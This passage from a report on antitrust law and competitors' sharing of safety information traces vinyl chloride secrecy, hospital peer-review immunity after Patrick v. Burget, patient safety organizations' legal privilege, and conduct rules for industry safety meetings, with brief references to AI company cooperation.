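More than a decade before Bhopal, chemical companies had shared important safety evidence about vinyl chloride, the gas used to make the plastic PVC, and agreed to keep the evidence to themselves. In the early 1970s the legal limit for the gas in American workplaces was 500 parts per million (ppm). *Vinyl chloride*, a history by Soffritti, Sass and colleagues for the European Environment Agency, describes how companies had already exchanged confidential reports in the 1960s about a painful bone disease among PVC workers.

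In 1970 an Italian researcher, P. L. Viola, reported that rats developed tumours after breathing vinyl chloride at 30,000 ppm, far above the workplace limit. European manufacturers then helped pay for larger experiments by Cesare Maltoni in Bologna. To get the results, American companies agreed in October 1972 to keep them confidential until the European sponsors agreed to release them. At a meeting in Washington on November 14, the American companies learned that Maltoni had found cancers in animals at 250 ppm, half the legal limit for workers.

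In January 1973 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal agency that researches workplace hazards, asked for information on the dangers of vinyl chloride. Company documents collected in PBS's *The Program* show disagreement over how to respond. A March letter mentioned a moral obligation not to withhold significant information from the government. In May the trade association's position was that "we should not volunteer reference to the European project" but could not deny knowing of it if asked. Ten days later, someone at Union Carbide warned that an association letter could look like evidence of "an illegal conspiracy by industry" if the information stayed secret.

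Company representatives met NIOSH on July 17, and accounts of the meeting conflict. Soffritti and colleagues say that nobody mentioned the tumours at 250 ppm. But the association's notes, which Best (1973) circulated in *Vinyl Chloride Research Program*, record that a representative of the British company ICI gave 250 ppm as the lowest level at which tumours had appeared. The notes date from two days after the meeting, before the dispute arose, so they are fairly good evidence that he said this.

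They are weaker evidence that NIOSH understood the danger. The ICI representative gave the figure only in reply to a question, after saying that there was no reason so far to suspect a threat to human health. NIOSH staff later had no note or memory of the figure. After the presentation, a Union Carbide employee wrote that it had made hasty action by NIOSH less likely.

In January 1974, B.F. Goodrich disclosed that three workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of a rare liver cancer that killed about two dozen Americans a year. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit on workers' exposure to vinyl chloride to 50 ppm that April and later to 1 ppm. The plastics industry challenged the new limit and lost in January 1975, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld*. Industry had predicted costs of up to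 $90 billion, but a later analysis put them at $278 million.

The association's Albert Clark defended its conduct in a 1975 letter to *Science*. He compared the agreement to the confidentiality terms that research sponsors commonly accept, and pointed out that Maltoni had shown preliminary results at a conference in April 1973 with an official of the National Cancer Institute present. Clark admitted the agreement existed, so that is not in dispute. Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner, the historians who uncovered many of the documents, had worked with injured workers in litigation, and the industry paid another historian to write a critique of their book. Markowitz and Rosner replied in *The Chemical Industry's Attack on Historians*, published by History News Network, that the documents supported their account.

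The agreement probably harmed workers, but nobody can say how much because nobody can identify the people it made ill. In the roughly fourteen months between the Washington meeting and Goodrich's announcement, workers continued to breathe vinyl chloride at levels the companies had reason to think dangerous. This kind of cancer takes many years to develop, so the Louisville deaths resulted from earlier exposure, and any illnesses caused by those extra months would have appeared later.

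No well-known antitrust case challenged the agreement, and one would have faced serious difficulties. The companies had not agreed on prices or output or shut out a competitor. A private plaintiff can collect treble damages only for an injury to "business or property", which does not cover a worker's cancer. Companies that bought vinyl chloride or PVC might have had the best antitrust argument, that the sellers had jointly hidden a defect. This would have resembled the case against the Indiana dentists who jointly withheld x-rays, but the Supreme Court did not decide that case until 1986.

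Other kinds of law did not necessarily help either. The family of the worker Claude Taylor sued PVC companies and a trade association for failure to warn, fraud and civil conspiracy, as Judge Lipez recounts in *June A. Taylor, et al., Plaintiffs, Appellants*. All three claims failed on appeal, according to FindLaw's *Taylor v. Airco, Inc., No. 07-2422* (2009). On conspiracy, the court held that no reasonable jury could find that the defendants had substantially helped Taylor's employer deceive him.

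A pool can therefore avoid antitrust liability and still leave people in danger. The vinyl chloride companies promised one another confidentiality, as participants in most safety pools do, but they could not warn anyone without the European sponsors' consent. INPO's arrangement is safer in this respect because its secrecy does not cover defects that must be reported to the NRC.

### Federal rules and the Chemical Safety Board

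Federal rules require chemical companies to investigate many of the incidents that would be useful in a shared pool of safety data. Under OSHA's process safety management standard, in force since 1992, a plant with large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals must analyse its hazards. It also has 48 hours to begin investigating any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release. The standard doesn't require the company to share its findings with other companies.

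The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a parallel rule to protect people who live near plants. In 2024 it added requirements, including outside audits after some accidents. The EPA announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider these requirements, and in February 2026 it proposed to remove or weaken many of them.

The Chemical Safety Board does for chemical accidents roughly what the NTSB does for aviation. Congress created it in 1990, and it began work in 1998. It investigates serious accidents and publishes reports that name the company and explain what went wrong, but it cannot issue fines or regulations. Congress barred plaintiffs from using the board's conclusions in lawsuits for damages. Section 1 does not apply to a company that reads one of these reports and fixes its own plant. But the board investigates only a small share of accidents and few near misses.

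In 2025 the White House proposed closing the board by the end of September 2026. Congress instead funded it for the 2026 fiscal year, but it still depends on annual appropriations. If the board closed, chemical companies would have to rely more on one another for detailed accounts of serious accidents, which CCPS's database would provide without the names.

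## Hospital peer review: Patrick v. Burget and immunity by statute

Unlike INPO, ASIAS and CCPS, hospital peer review has immunity from some antitrust claims. In peer review, doctors judge whether a colleague can safely keep treating patients at their hospital. Doctors in the same specialty are usually best able to judge the colleague's work, but they may also compete with the colleague for patients.

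Many American doctors run their own practices and treat patients at hospitals that do not employ them. To treat patients there, they need the hospital's permission, known as clinical privileges. The hospital's board decides who gets privileges, but it relies heavily on committees of doctors. In *Bryan v. James E. Holmes Regional Medical Center* (1994), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, described a hospital in Melbourne, Florida, where an executive committee of doctors investigated complaints and recommended penalties. The accused doctor could then ask for a hearing before seven other members of the medical staff, and could appeal to the board.

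The antitrust risk in peer review comes from excluding competitors, not from pooling data. A committee that reads a surgeon's case files learns little that would help its members fix prices. But if it persuades the hospital to withdraw the surgeon's privileges, the surgeon's patients have to go to another surgeon, who may sit on the committee. Hospitals also pool reports of medical errors, but a separate law protects that practice.

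A hospital that keeps a bad doctor for fear that the doctor will sue may instead face a suit from a patient. In 1965 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a negligence claim against a hospital where a doctor had put a cast on a patient's broken leg so badly that it cut off the circulation, and the patient lost the leg below the knee. Horner (1990), in *The Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986*, lists later decisions from other states that also held hospitals responsible for the doctors they allowed to practice.

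### The surgeon in Astoria

Astoria, Oregon, had about 10,000 people and one hospital, Columbia Memorial. Most of the hospital's medical staff were partners or employees of a group practice, the Astoria Clinic. Timothy Patrick, a general and vascular surgeon, joined the clinic as an employee in 1972. A year later the partners invited him to become a partner, but he declined and opened his own competing practice.

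According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), the clinic's doctors then refused to deal with him. They sent surgical patients to surgeons as far as 50 miles away, even when the clinic had no general surgeon of its own. They often declined to give second opinions on his patients, and the clinic's surgeons would not cover for him when he was away. The doctors also repeatedly criticised him for failing to get second opinions and adequate cover.

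In 1979 Gary Boelling, a partner in the clinic, complained that Patrick had left a patient with a newly hired associate, who then left the patient unattended. The hospital's executive committee referred this and other cases to the state's Board of Medical Examiners, which licenses doctors. Another partner in the clinic, Franklin Russell, chaired the board's investigating committee and drafted the board's letter of reprimand to Patrick. When Patrick went to court, the board retracted the whole letter.

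Two years later a third partner, Richard Harris, asked the executive committee to review Patrick's privileges, and it recommended ending them. Patrick demanded a hearing. Boelling chaired the five-member panel, whose members refused to testify about whether they were biased against Patrick. He resigned before the panel decided.

Patrick had already sued the clinic's partners under the Sherman Act. The trial judge told the jury that it could find for him only if the partners had specifically intended to injure or destroy competition. The jury found Boelling, Russell and Harris liable under Section 1 and all the defendants liable under Section 2, which forbids monopolisation. It awarded $650,000, which the judge trebled to $1.95 million as the law requires.

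In 1986 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the award. It agreed that there was substantial evidence of bad faith, and called the partners' conduct "shabby, unprincipled and unprofessional". But it held that the partners were immune because Oregon had a policy of encouraging peer review and supervised it.

The American Medical Association urged the Supreme Court to uphold that ruling, and the federal government urged it to reverse. On May 16, 1988, all eight justices who took part sided with Patrick. The Ninth Circuit then returned the case to the trial court.

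### What counts as active supervision

State-action immunity dates from *Parker v. Brown* (1943), in which a raisin producer challenged a Californian programme that restricted competition among growers to keep prices stable. The Supreme Court held that Congress had not meant the Sherman Act to stop states from regulating their own economies. Later decisions extended the immunity to private parties who carry out a state's clearly expressed policy of restricting competition, provided the state actively supervises what they do.

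The Court decided *Patrick* on the supervision condition alone. That condition requires state officials to have and use the power to review particular anticompetitive acts and reject those that do not fit the state's policy. The clinic's partners named three possible supervisors, and the Court rejected all three.

Oregon's Health Division licensed hospitals and could take one to court for having no peer-review procedure. But it could not overturn a hospital's decision to end a doctor's privileges, which was what Patrick was complaining about. Hospitals had to tell the Board of Medical Examiners when they ended a doctor's privileges, apparently so that the board could consider acting against the doctor's licence, but the board could not restore the privileges.

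The state courts were the most promising candidate, but no Oregon court had ever clearly held that a doctor could get judicial review of a private hospital's decision. Even if review was available, Oregon's judges had indicated that they would check only whether the hospital had used a reasonable procedure and had some evidence of a threat to patients, not whether the decision was right. The Supreme Court left open whether more searching judicial review could ever be enough.

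The partners also argued that doctors would stop taking part in peer review if it exposed them to antitrust suits, and that patients would suffer. As in the engineers' case, the Court replied that this argument should be addressed to Congress.

Under *Patrick*, members of a safety body can rely on a state for antitrust immunity only if state officials review each decision that restricts competition and have the power to reverse it. A law requiring the body to exist is not enough, even if an agency also inspects the body's procedures.

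In *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court applied the same standard to a state agency. Six of the board's eight members had to be practising dentists, elected by the state's other dentists. Dentists in North Carolina had earned substantial fees from whitening teeth since the 1990s, but by 2003 non-dentists were offering the service for less. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices rather than danger to customers.

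Starting in 2006, the board sent at least 47 letters telling its members' competitors to stop whitening teeth, often warning that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. State law did not say whether whitening counted as dentistry. The board also wrote to shopping malls, advising them to consider evicting the whitening kiosks. The competitors stopped offering the service. When the FTC brought a case, the board argued that it had acted for safety reasons, but the FTC rejected this because it had extensive evidence that the service was safe.

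The board argued that it needed no supervision because it was part of the state. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. If active participants in a market control the agency that regulates it, they may confuse their own interests with the state's, even if they act in good faith. Such an agency therefore needs active supervision, just as a private association does. The supervisor must review the substance of the agency's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and actually decide whether to use that power. The supervisor cannot be a participant in the market.

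Justice Alito, dissenting, thought that an agency created by the legislature was plainly part of the state, whoever sat on it. He also pointed out that the majority did not explain how many practitioners amount to a "controlling number", or whether a dentist who stops practising during a term on the board is still an active participant. States that want experts on their boards have to guess the answers. A state that set up a board of AI companies to supervise their own cooperation would face the same difficulty.

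### The Health Care Quality Improvement Act

Congress protected peer review before *Patrick* reached the Supreme Court. The President signed the Health Care Quality Improvement Act on November 14, 1986, eighteen months before the Court ruled. The Court explained in a footnote that the Act did not help the Astoria doctors because it was not retroactive. The common account reverses this order. For example, NAMSS's *The Healthcare Quality Improvement Act*, a summary by an association of hospital staff who handle doctors' credentials, describes the statute as a result of the *Patrick* decision. The summary could be partly right, because the jury's verdict did come before the Act and may have influenced Congress.

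Congress also had broader reasons for the Act. Its findings, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* (2021), refer to rising malpractice and to incompetent doctors who moved to states where nobody knew their record. Congress also found that the threat of damages, including treble damages under antitrust law, "unreasonably discourages" doctors from reviewing one another. Most states already had their own immunity laws for peer review, according to figures Horner takes from the congressional hearings. However, a state cannot excuse a federal antitrust violation just by declaring the conduct lawful. It must also actively supervise the conduct, which Oregon had not done, so only Congress could remove the threat without such supervision.

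Reviewers are immune from damages if they act:

- in the reasonable belief that the action will further good health care
- after a reasonable effort to find out the facts
- after giving the doctor adequate notice and a hearing, or other procedures that are fair in the circumstances
- in the reasonable belief that the facts they found justify the action.

A court must presume that the reviewers met all four conditions unless the doctor shows that they probably did not. This reverses the usual rule, under which defendants who claim an immunity must prove that they qualify for it. A judge who thinks no reasonable jury could agree with the doctor can end the case before trial.

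The statute describes a hearing that always satisfies the third condition. The doctor gets at least 30 days' notice and may bring a lawyer, question witnesses and obtain a written decision with reasons. Nobody who decides the case may be in direct economic competition with the doctor. A hospital that doesn't meet all these requirements can still argue that its procedure was fair. A hospital can also restrict a doctor for up to 14 days while it investigates, or suspend a doctor immediately and hold the hearing afterwards if waiting might put somebody in imminent danger.

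The immunity covers only decisions about an individual doctor's competence or professional conduct. It does not apply if the main reason for the decision was the doctor's fees, advertising or other efforts to win business, or the doctor's work for a prepaid health plan. A professional society loses its protection for five years after a court or the FTC finds that it restricted practitioners anticompetitively. An agreement between two hospitals about safety standards or an exchange of accident data would fall outside the Act.

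When the immunity applies, it protects reviewers from paying damages to the doctor but does not stop the doctor from suing. In *Manion v. Evans* (1993) the Sixth Circuit held that the Act gives reviewers no right to avoid a trial. The doctor can still seek an injunction, which could order the hospital to restore privileges, or damages under civil rights law. The Justice Department and state attorneys general can also still sue.

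Witnesses get stronger protection than reviewers. Anyone who gives a review body information about a doctor is immune from damages unless the information is false and the person knew it.

The Act also lets reviewers who met the four conditions and largely won recover their legal costs from a doctor who sued them, if the doctor's claim was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith. In ordinary antitrust cases, only winning plaintiffs recover their attorney's fees.

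In return for the immunity, a hospital must tell the state medical board when it restricts a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days or accepts a doctor's resignation during an investigation. The report then goes to what is now the National Practitioner Data Bank. Insurers must report malpractice payments. Every hospital must check the data bank when a doctor applies for privileges and every two years thereafter. If it doesn't, courts will presume in a malpractice case that it knew what the data bank contained. A hospital that substantially fails to report can lose its immunity for three years, but only after the government has investigated, given it a chance to comply and published its name.

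The data bank is also a way for competing hospitals to share safety information, but its records, unlike those in ASIAS or the chemical companies' database, are useful only because they name the doctor. They are confidential, and anyone who discloses them improperly faces a fine, but other hospitals can see them. A decision at one hospital can therefore damage a doctor's prospects everywhere, which makes exclusion more serious than it was when Patrick resigned.

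### The Act in court

Kadzielski, a lawyer writing in the journal *Health Progress*, called *Austin v. McNamara* the first case in the country to apply the immunity. George Austin, a neurosurgeon, moved to Santa Barbara, California, in 1981. He said the other neurosurgeons there attacked his judgment in meetings and refused to cover for him. In 1986 one of them, the chief of surgery at Santa Barbara Cottage Hospital, reviewed 30 of Austin's cases from the previous year and alleged deficiencies in 26. Two outside neurosurgeons gave a generally favourable report but recommended more monitoring.

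A hospital committee asked for six months of monitoring. About three months later, on November 17, the chief of staff suspended Austin. The Act had taken effect three days earlier. Austin appealed within the hospital to a panel of impartial doctors and a retired judge. The panel found that he had treated one patient below the proper standard but that the decision to remove him was unreasonable. It restored his privileges, with conditions, after about seven months.

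Austin sued for antitrust damages and lost without a trial. In *Austin v. McNamara* (1992), the Ninth Circuit held by two votes to one that his colleagues' hostility was irrelevant, because the Act requires only that reviewers could reasonably have believed that the facts justified their action. The panel's finding in Austin's favour did not show that such a belief was unreasonable, since a reasonable belief can be wrong.

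The Act did not cover the refusals to stand in for Austin, so the court considered those under ordinary antitrust law. He lost on those claims too because he had shown harm only to himself, not to competition. He had kept his privileges at other hospitals in the area. Patrick's claim was stronger partly because Astoria had only one hospital.

The Florida case, *Bryan*, was about conduct rather than skill. Colleagues generally regarded Floyd Bryan as an excellent surgeon, but his hospital had more than fifty written reports of his abusive or disruptive behaviour. He once falsely told a nurse supervisor that a patient had hanged himself, and later said it was a joke meant to teach her responsibility. After warnings, counselling and suspensions, the hospital ended his privileges in November 1990. A jury found that the hospital had broken its own bylaws and awarded him nearly $4.2 million for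 breach of contract. The Eleventh Circuit reversed because the Act, with few exceptions, bars damages under any law, not only antitrust law.

In *Mathews v. Lancaster General Hospital* (1996), the Third Circuit similarly upheld a pretrial judgment against a Pennsylvania orthopaedic surgeon who claimed that his competitors had conspired to restrict his privileges.

The case with the largest sums at stake arose in Dallas. On May 12, 1998, Lawrence Poliner, a cardiologist with a solo practice, missed a completely blocked artery while treating a heart-attack patient at Presbyterian Hospital. The hospital had recently questioned his care of several other patients. The next day the department chair, James Knochel, asked Poliner to agree to a temporary ban on working in the laboratory where cardiologists thread tubes into the heart, with suspension as the alternative. Knochel refused to give him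 more time to consult a lawyer, and Poliner signed the agreement.

Six cardiologists then reviewed 44 of Poliner's cases and judged the care substandard in more than half. The hospital extended the ban and, on June 12, suspended him from that work. In November a hearing committee concluded that the evidence available in June had justified the suspension, but recommended reinstating him with conditions.

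Poliner sued under antitrust and other laws, arguing that the hospital's dominant cardiology groups saw his solo practice as a threat. The trial judge ruled that the June suspension was immune, which left the jury only state-law claims over the 29 days of temporary restrictions. Because of that ruling, the jury never heard what the six cardiologists had concluded.

Poliner proved about $10,000 in lost income, but the jury awarded him more than $360 million, nearly all of it for mental anguish, injury to his career and punishment. He chose to recover on his defamation claim, and the judge cut the award to $22.5 million and added more than $11 million in interest. In *Poliner v. Texas Health Systems* (2008), the Fifth Circuit threw out the whole award. It held that the temporary restrictions met all four conditions for immunity, and that a hospital does not lose immunity by breaking its bylaws.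 It also doubted that Poliner had proved an anticompetitive motive, but said that motive did not matter. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to CertPool.

### Reviews in bad faith

Critics object that the Act protects reviewers who want to get rid of a competitor, as long as they can point to a real mistake and follow a decent procedure. Most doctors who have practised long enough have made mistakes. Horner warned in 1990 of serious loopholes, and of hospitals using the data bank as a pretext for denying privileges and escaping antitrust liability. Law Journal Newsletters (2008) observed that the Act had "squelched many hopes" of compensation for abuses of peer review.

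Judge Pregerson, dissenting in *Austin*, quoted a House committee's concern that the immunity might become a "shield for anti-competitive economic actions". The committee had first considered protecting reviews made in good faith, but switched to "reasonable belief" because it worried that courts would look only at the reviewers' state of mind. That change should have made the immunity harder to get, since an honest but careless reviewer no longer qualified. But it also allowed courts to ignore malice, which would have been central under a good-faith test.

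Pregerson thought evidence of motive should still count, because it helps show whether reviewers really held the belief they claim. That inference seems sound. If a competitor finds fault with 26 of 30 cases, a judge has more reason to doubt the count than if a stranger had produced it. But in a small specialty almost every reviewer is a competitor, so nearly every disciplined doctor could allege a bad motive and demand a trial.

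The Fifth Circuit gave the main reply in *Poliner*. It accepted that the Act "may work harsh outcomes", but said Congress had judged these worth it to remove incompetent doctors and protect patients. If a doctor could defeat the immunity by finding experts who disagreed with the reviewers years later, few people would agree to be reviewers. The jury's award of more than $360 million over 29 days of restrictions makes that fear understandable. The court added that a doctor facing a malicious review can still ask for an injunction.

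An injunction is an incomplete remedy because it does not repay the income a doctor has already lost, and patients who have found another surgeon may not come back. Whether Congress struck the right balance is also not clear from the court decisions, because they do not establish how many reviews are malicious or how many doctors would refuse to serve as reviewers without the immunity.

Reviewers sometimes lose the protection. In an order published by the law firm Horty Springer, a federal court refused immunity for an action taken in April 2003 because the defendants had not first made a reasonable effort to get the facts. That requirement is probably the most useful one for a doctor with hostile colleagues, because a reviewer who has already decided on the result is less likely to investigate properly.

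Patrick would have had a harder case under the Act. The clinic's bad faith, which even the judges who ruled against him recognized, would not have been enough to win damages. He could have objected that Boelling was a direct competitor and should not have chaired the hearing, but the hospital could have answered that the procedure was fair overall. Patrick would then have had to persuade a judge that a reasonable jury could find it unfair.

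## Patient safety organizations: legal privilege for pooled data

Hospitals that pool reports of medical errors have a privilege that keeps the reports out of lawsuits, rather than the immunity from damages that doctors have when they review a colleague's work. Congress created the privilege in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, after the Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* called for a national system for reporting errors. Hospitals had been reluctant to contribute reports that a patient's lawyer might use against them.

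A hospital can voluntarily sign a contract with a patient safety organization (PSO), which collects and analyses error reports from several healthcare providers. A PSO may be a non-profit, a consulting firm or part of a hospital group, but not a health insurer. It must have contracts with at least two providers in every two-year period, and certify every three years that it meets the Act's criteria. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), keeps the list of PSOs. PSOs began work after HHS issued its rules, *Patient Safety Organizations and Patient Safety Work Product* (2008), which are in 42 CFR Part 3. By 2023 the list had 108 organizations.

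### What happens to one error report

Suppose a nurse finds that a pump has given a patient ten times the intended dose of a drug. The nurse notes the dose and the patient's reaction in the medical record, which the patient's lawyer can still obtain. The nurse writes a separate report for the hospital's "patient safety evaluation system", its process for gathering information for its patient safety organization (PSO).

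The separate report becomes "patient safety work product" if the hospital prepared it for a PSO, sends it to one, and could improve safety by doing so. The Act also covers the hospital's own analysis within that system and anything the PSO writes during its safety work. It does not cover original records, so a hospital cannot protect a medical record by sending the PSO a copy.

With a few exceptions, nobody can obtain patient safety work product through a subpoena, pretrial discovery or a freedom of information request, or use it as evidence. The people who hold it must also keep it confidential. The Act set a penalty of up to $10,000 for each knowing or reckless disclosure that identifies a provider, a patient or the person who made the report. A hospital may not punish a nurse for reporting in good faith.

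The PSO compares the report with similar ones from other hospitals and sends back what it learns. One hospital told the HHS inspector general that its PSO had warned members about a malfunctioning medical device, which helped the hospital find and fix its own (*Patient Safety Organizations*, HHS OIG, 2019). PSOs also analyse the causes of particular errors, show hospitals how they compare with their peers, and run "safe tables", confidential meetings where staff from different hospitals discuss what went wrong. One PSO said its membership had quadrupled since it began offering safe tables, because people who hesitate to submit a written report will still talk.

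The PSO can also send the report to a contractor that de-identifies it for AHRQ's national databases. No federal agency sees the identifiable version. AHRQ publishes national figures from the databases. The contractor was ready to receive data in 2012, but AHRQ did not open the public website until June 2019, partly because de-identification had removed much of what made the data useful.

Few reports reach the databases. According to HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), the databases received 200,110 reports in 2022, while one PSO collects about 500,000 a year. Only three of the 44 PSOs that said they worked with hospitals contributed that year. The databases accept only reports that use AHRQ's standard definitions, and about half of those PSOs use them. The databases mostly produce broad trends that hospitals find unhelpful. Some hospitals also fear that HHS, which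 runs Medicare, will punish them for what they report.

### What the privilege does in an antitrust case

The Act does not mention antitrust. Courts are reluctant to infer antitrust exemptions, and the 1986 peer-review law shows that Congress knew how to bar antitrust damages when it wanted to. The Sherman Act therefore applies to members of a PSO as it does to other competitors.

The privilege would still limit the evidence available in a lawsuit. If the pump's manufacturer sued, claiming that several hospitals had used their PSO to organise a boycott, it could not get the error reports or the PSO's analysis of them, and neither could the Justice Department with a civil subpoena. Airlines and nuclear utilities have weaker protection, because aviation's confidentiality laws and the *Critical Mass* ruling restrict only what the government discloses.

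The manufacturer could still obtain ordinary emails and purchasing contracts, question the hospitals' buyers, and show that the hospitals all cancelled their orders in the same week. A conversation about fixing prices at a safe table would probably not count as work product, since it has nothing to do with safety. A joint decision to stop buying a dangerous pump is harder to classify. The hospitals would be legally safer if the PSO reported the fault and each hospital decided alone what to buy.

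The privilege also has an exception for criminal cases. A judge can release work product after examining it privately and finding that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere. Price fixing is a federal crime, so the privilege is weakest for the most serious antitrust offences.

The privilege can even hinder a defendant. Hospitals that wanted to show a court their notes to prove they had discussed only dosing errors would need permission from every provider identified in the notes, or a version that identifies nobody.

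PSO members also have some protection against complaints about exclusion, because hospitals can choose between PSOs. Of the 44 PSOs that worked with hospitals in 2023, 28 said they served every state. A hospital that one PSO turned away could probably join another, whereas a nuclear operator has no alternative to INPO.

### How courts have narrowed the privilege

State law may require a hospital to record certain errors, and the hospital may want to send the same report to its PSO. In 2012 an Illinois appeals court held that a pharmacy's incident reports were privileged. But in 2014 the Kentucky Supreme Court ruled that the Act does not protect reports that providers create to comply with state law, and Florida's highest court reached a similar conclusion in 2017. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the Kentucky or Florida case.

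The Act supports these rulings. It excludes from the privilege information that a provider keeps separately from its evaluation system, and it preserves providers' duties to keep records under state law. When HHS issued its rules, it said in the Federal Register that providers must meet their other reporting obligations with material that is not work product. Otherwise a hospital could hide a record that the state requires by sending it to a PSO. HHS repeated in 2016 that the privilege does not cover information prepared for other purposes. The Kentucky court confirmed the same year that documents made solely for a PSO are privileged.

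The distinction is reasonable but hard to apply. A hospital may have to describe the same event twice, and can lose the privilege if it mixes up the two purposes. In HHS OIG's 2019 survey, 57% of the hospitals that worked with a PSO found it challenging to determine what counted as work product. One PSO said that some hospitals in Florida had not reported safety information because they were unsure it would stay protected.

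Experts at one patient advocacy group told the inspector general they had the opposite worry, that hospitals may send a report to a PSO just to keep it from the patient's family. The family can still get the medical record, but it may not explain why the error happened.

### How many hospitals take part, and what they gain

The 2019 survey asked a random sample of 600 general hospitals about PSOs, and 474 replied. An estimated 59% worked with one. Of those, 97% found it valuable, 80% said its feedback had helped prevent errors, and 63% believed it had measurably improved safety. The privilege seems to have mattered to them, because 83% called the legal protections a very important reason for joining. Among hospitals that had not joined, 97% thought a PSO would duplicate other safety work, and nearly three quarters cited uncertainty about the protections.

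HHS OIG did not check these answers, and hospitals that dislike a voluntary service tend to leave it. But nationally, it found that 27% of Medicare patients in hospital were harmed by their care in 2008, before most PSOs had done much, and 25% in 2018. PSOs may have prevented some harm, since these figures do not separate their effect from other changes, but they evidently did not transform hospital safety. PSOs also cannot analyse errors that nobody records, and hospitals' own reporting and other surveillance systems had missed 49% of the harmful events.

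HHS OIG concluded in 2025 that PSOs had helped some hospitals and health systems but that the program had "fallen short" nationally. OIG found little research on whether the program as a whole works.

### Children's hospitals that agreed not to compete on safety

The best-known hospital network for sharing safety data, Solutions for Patient Safety, began in Ohio in 2009. The state had announced that hospitals would have to publish safety measures, none of them relevant to children. According to *Act Like a Child*, a talk published by Barnes-Jewish Hospital, the heads of Ohio's eight children's hospitals persuaded the state to accept measures suited to children. In return, they agreed to work together to eliminate the harms those measures covered. Two of the hospitals are 400 yards apart in Cleveland and "compete voraciously for market share".

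WTOP's *Patient Safety in Children's Hospitals* (2015) lists the founding commitments as no competition on patient safety, complete openness in sharing safety data, and a philosophy of "all teach all learn". Members adopt sets of recommended practices for preventing specific harms, such as the accidental removal of a breathing tube, and share their results. HealthExec reported that the network expanded nationally with money from an HHS program. It had more than 70 hospitals by 2015 and now has more than 135, according to Children's National's *For Our Colleagues*.

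Children's Mercy, a member hospital, states the rule as "will NOT compete on safety". That wording might concern an antitrust lawyer, since the Supreme Court counts safety among the things competition improves. In practice, members seem to mean that they will share useful methods, which leaves each hospital free to become safer than the rest. The rule would be legally riskier if it also stopped hospitals from telling patients about their own safety records. No well-known antitrust suit has tested the rule.

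The network does not appear to be a PSO. Children's National belongs to it and, separately, to a PSO run by the Children's Hospital Association. In *Child Health Patient Safety Organization*, the association promotes its PSO as a place where hospitals can discuss detailed cases under federal protection, which it says ordinary safety collaboratives lack. This suggests hospitals will share infection rates and prevention methods without the federal privilege, but want it before they describe individual errors.

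In 2017 the network reported that eight kinds of harm had fallen by between 9% and 71% at just over thirty hospitals during a three-year study. It also estimated that it had spared more than 9,000 children from harm since 2012 and saved $148.5 million. USA Health later published a count of more than 30,000 children spared since 2009. It gave the savings as $6.68 million, which is probably a misprint because it is far below the earlier figure.

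These are before-and-after comparisons. According to AHRQ PSNet's summary, the 2017 study had no control hospitals over the same period, so it cannot show that the network caused the improvement. Hospitals outside the network may have been improving too, as chemical companies outside Responsible Care were. Any estimate of children "spared" also depends on a guess about how many would otherwise have been harmed. A 71% fall is harder to attribute to a general trend than a 9% fall, but a proper test would need a comparison with similar hospitals that had not joined.

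### The agency that keeps the list

AHRQ has lost most of its staff since early 2025. That March, HHS announced that it would merge the agency into a new Office of Strategy. On April 1, HHS fired roughly half of AHRQ's remaining employees, according to KFF Health News' *What's Lost*. AHRQ had 298 employees in fiscal 2024 and 103 in December 2025, according to federal personnel data in Becker's Hospital Review's *Ranked*.

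Congress rejected the merger and gave AHRQ $345 million for fiscal 2026, Roll Call reported. Allen (2026), in *Trump Has Quietly Throttled an Agency Devoted to the Safety of American Healthcare*, found in July that the agency had spent less than $15 million on research grants that year, had issued no new ones for over a year, and had told researchers it was halting at least 104. HHS, which considers much of AHRQ's research wasteful or duplicative, has asked Congress to cut the agency's funding by a third in fiscal 2027, according to ArcaMax.

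The PSO program has continued. PSOs receive no federal money for their work, so the halt in grants does not directly affect them. The head of AHRQ's PSO division was due to introduce a webinar for healthcare providers in August 2026. In September AHRQ removed a PSO from the list for failing to correct problems, according to PolicyRisk's *Patient Safety Organizations* (2026). HHS OIG made four recommendations in 2025 and closed two of them in March 2026, including one to explain more clearly how the national databases protect hospitals' data. The other two remain open, with updates due in March 2027.

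The privilege could survive if AHRQ closed, because the Act makes the Secretary of HHS responsible for listing PSOs, and the Secretary could assign that job to another office. If nobody processed the certifications, however, new PSOs could not join the list and existing listings would expire within three years. Work product that hospitals had already submitted would stay privileged, but new reports to an unlisted organization would not qualify.

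Hospitals could also lose the pooled data. When HHS revokes a PSO's listing, the PSO must transfer its members' work product to another PSO with the members' approval, return it, or destroy it if returning it is impractical. Vizient's PSO, which voluntarily gave up its listing in January 2026, had 90 days to dispose of its work product. If many listings lapsed at once, few PSOs might be left to take over the data.

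If the federal patient safety organization (PSO) program ended, hospitals' antitrust position would hardly change. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality does not supervise what hospitals say at safe tables, the confidential meetings where they discuss safety problems, and its listing of PSOs never exempted hospitals from the Sherman Act. The national databases would be a modest loss, because few PSOs contribute to them. Losing the legal privilege would matter much more. Hospitals could still pool error reports, but a patient's lawyer could demand the new ones unless state law protected them.

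## Rules for meetings where competitors discuss safety

Most safety bodies have no equivalent of the immunity that protects hospital peer review or the privilege for reports to patient safety organizations, so they rely more on their own conduct rules.

The rules are usually short. AIChE's *Antitrust Guidelines* (2017) are six sentences long and should also cover CCPS, which is part of the institute. The American Chemistry Council has a one-page checklist, and IATA, the airlines' trade body, has two pages of rules for its events. CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers, has published rules about safety data but apparently no antitrust policy. Most of its members each control a single country's airspace, so they have less competition to restrain. The Frontier Model Forum says its legal arrangements ensure antitrust compliance but does not appear to have published any meeting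 rules.

### Who may join

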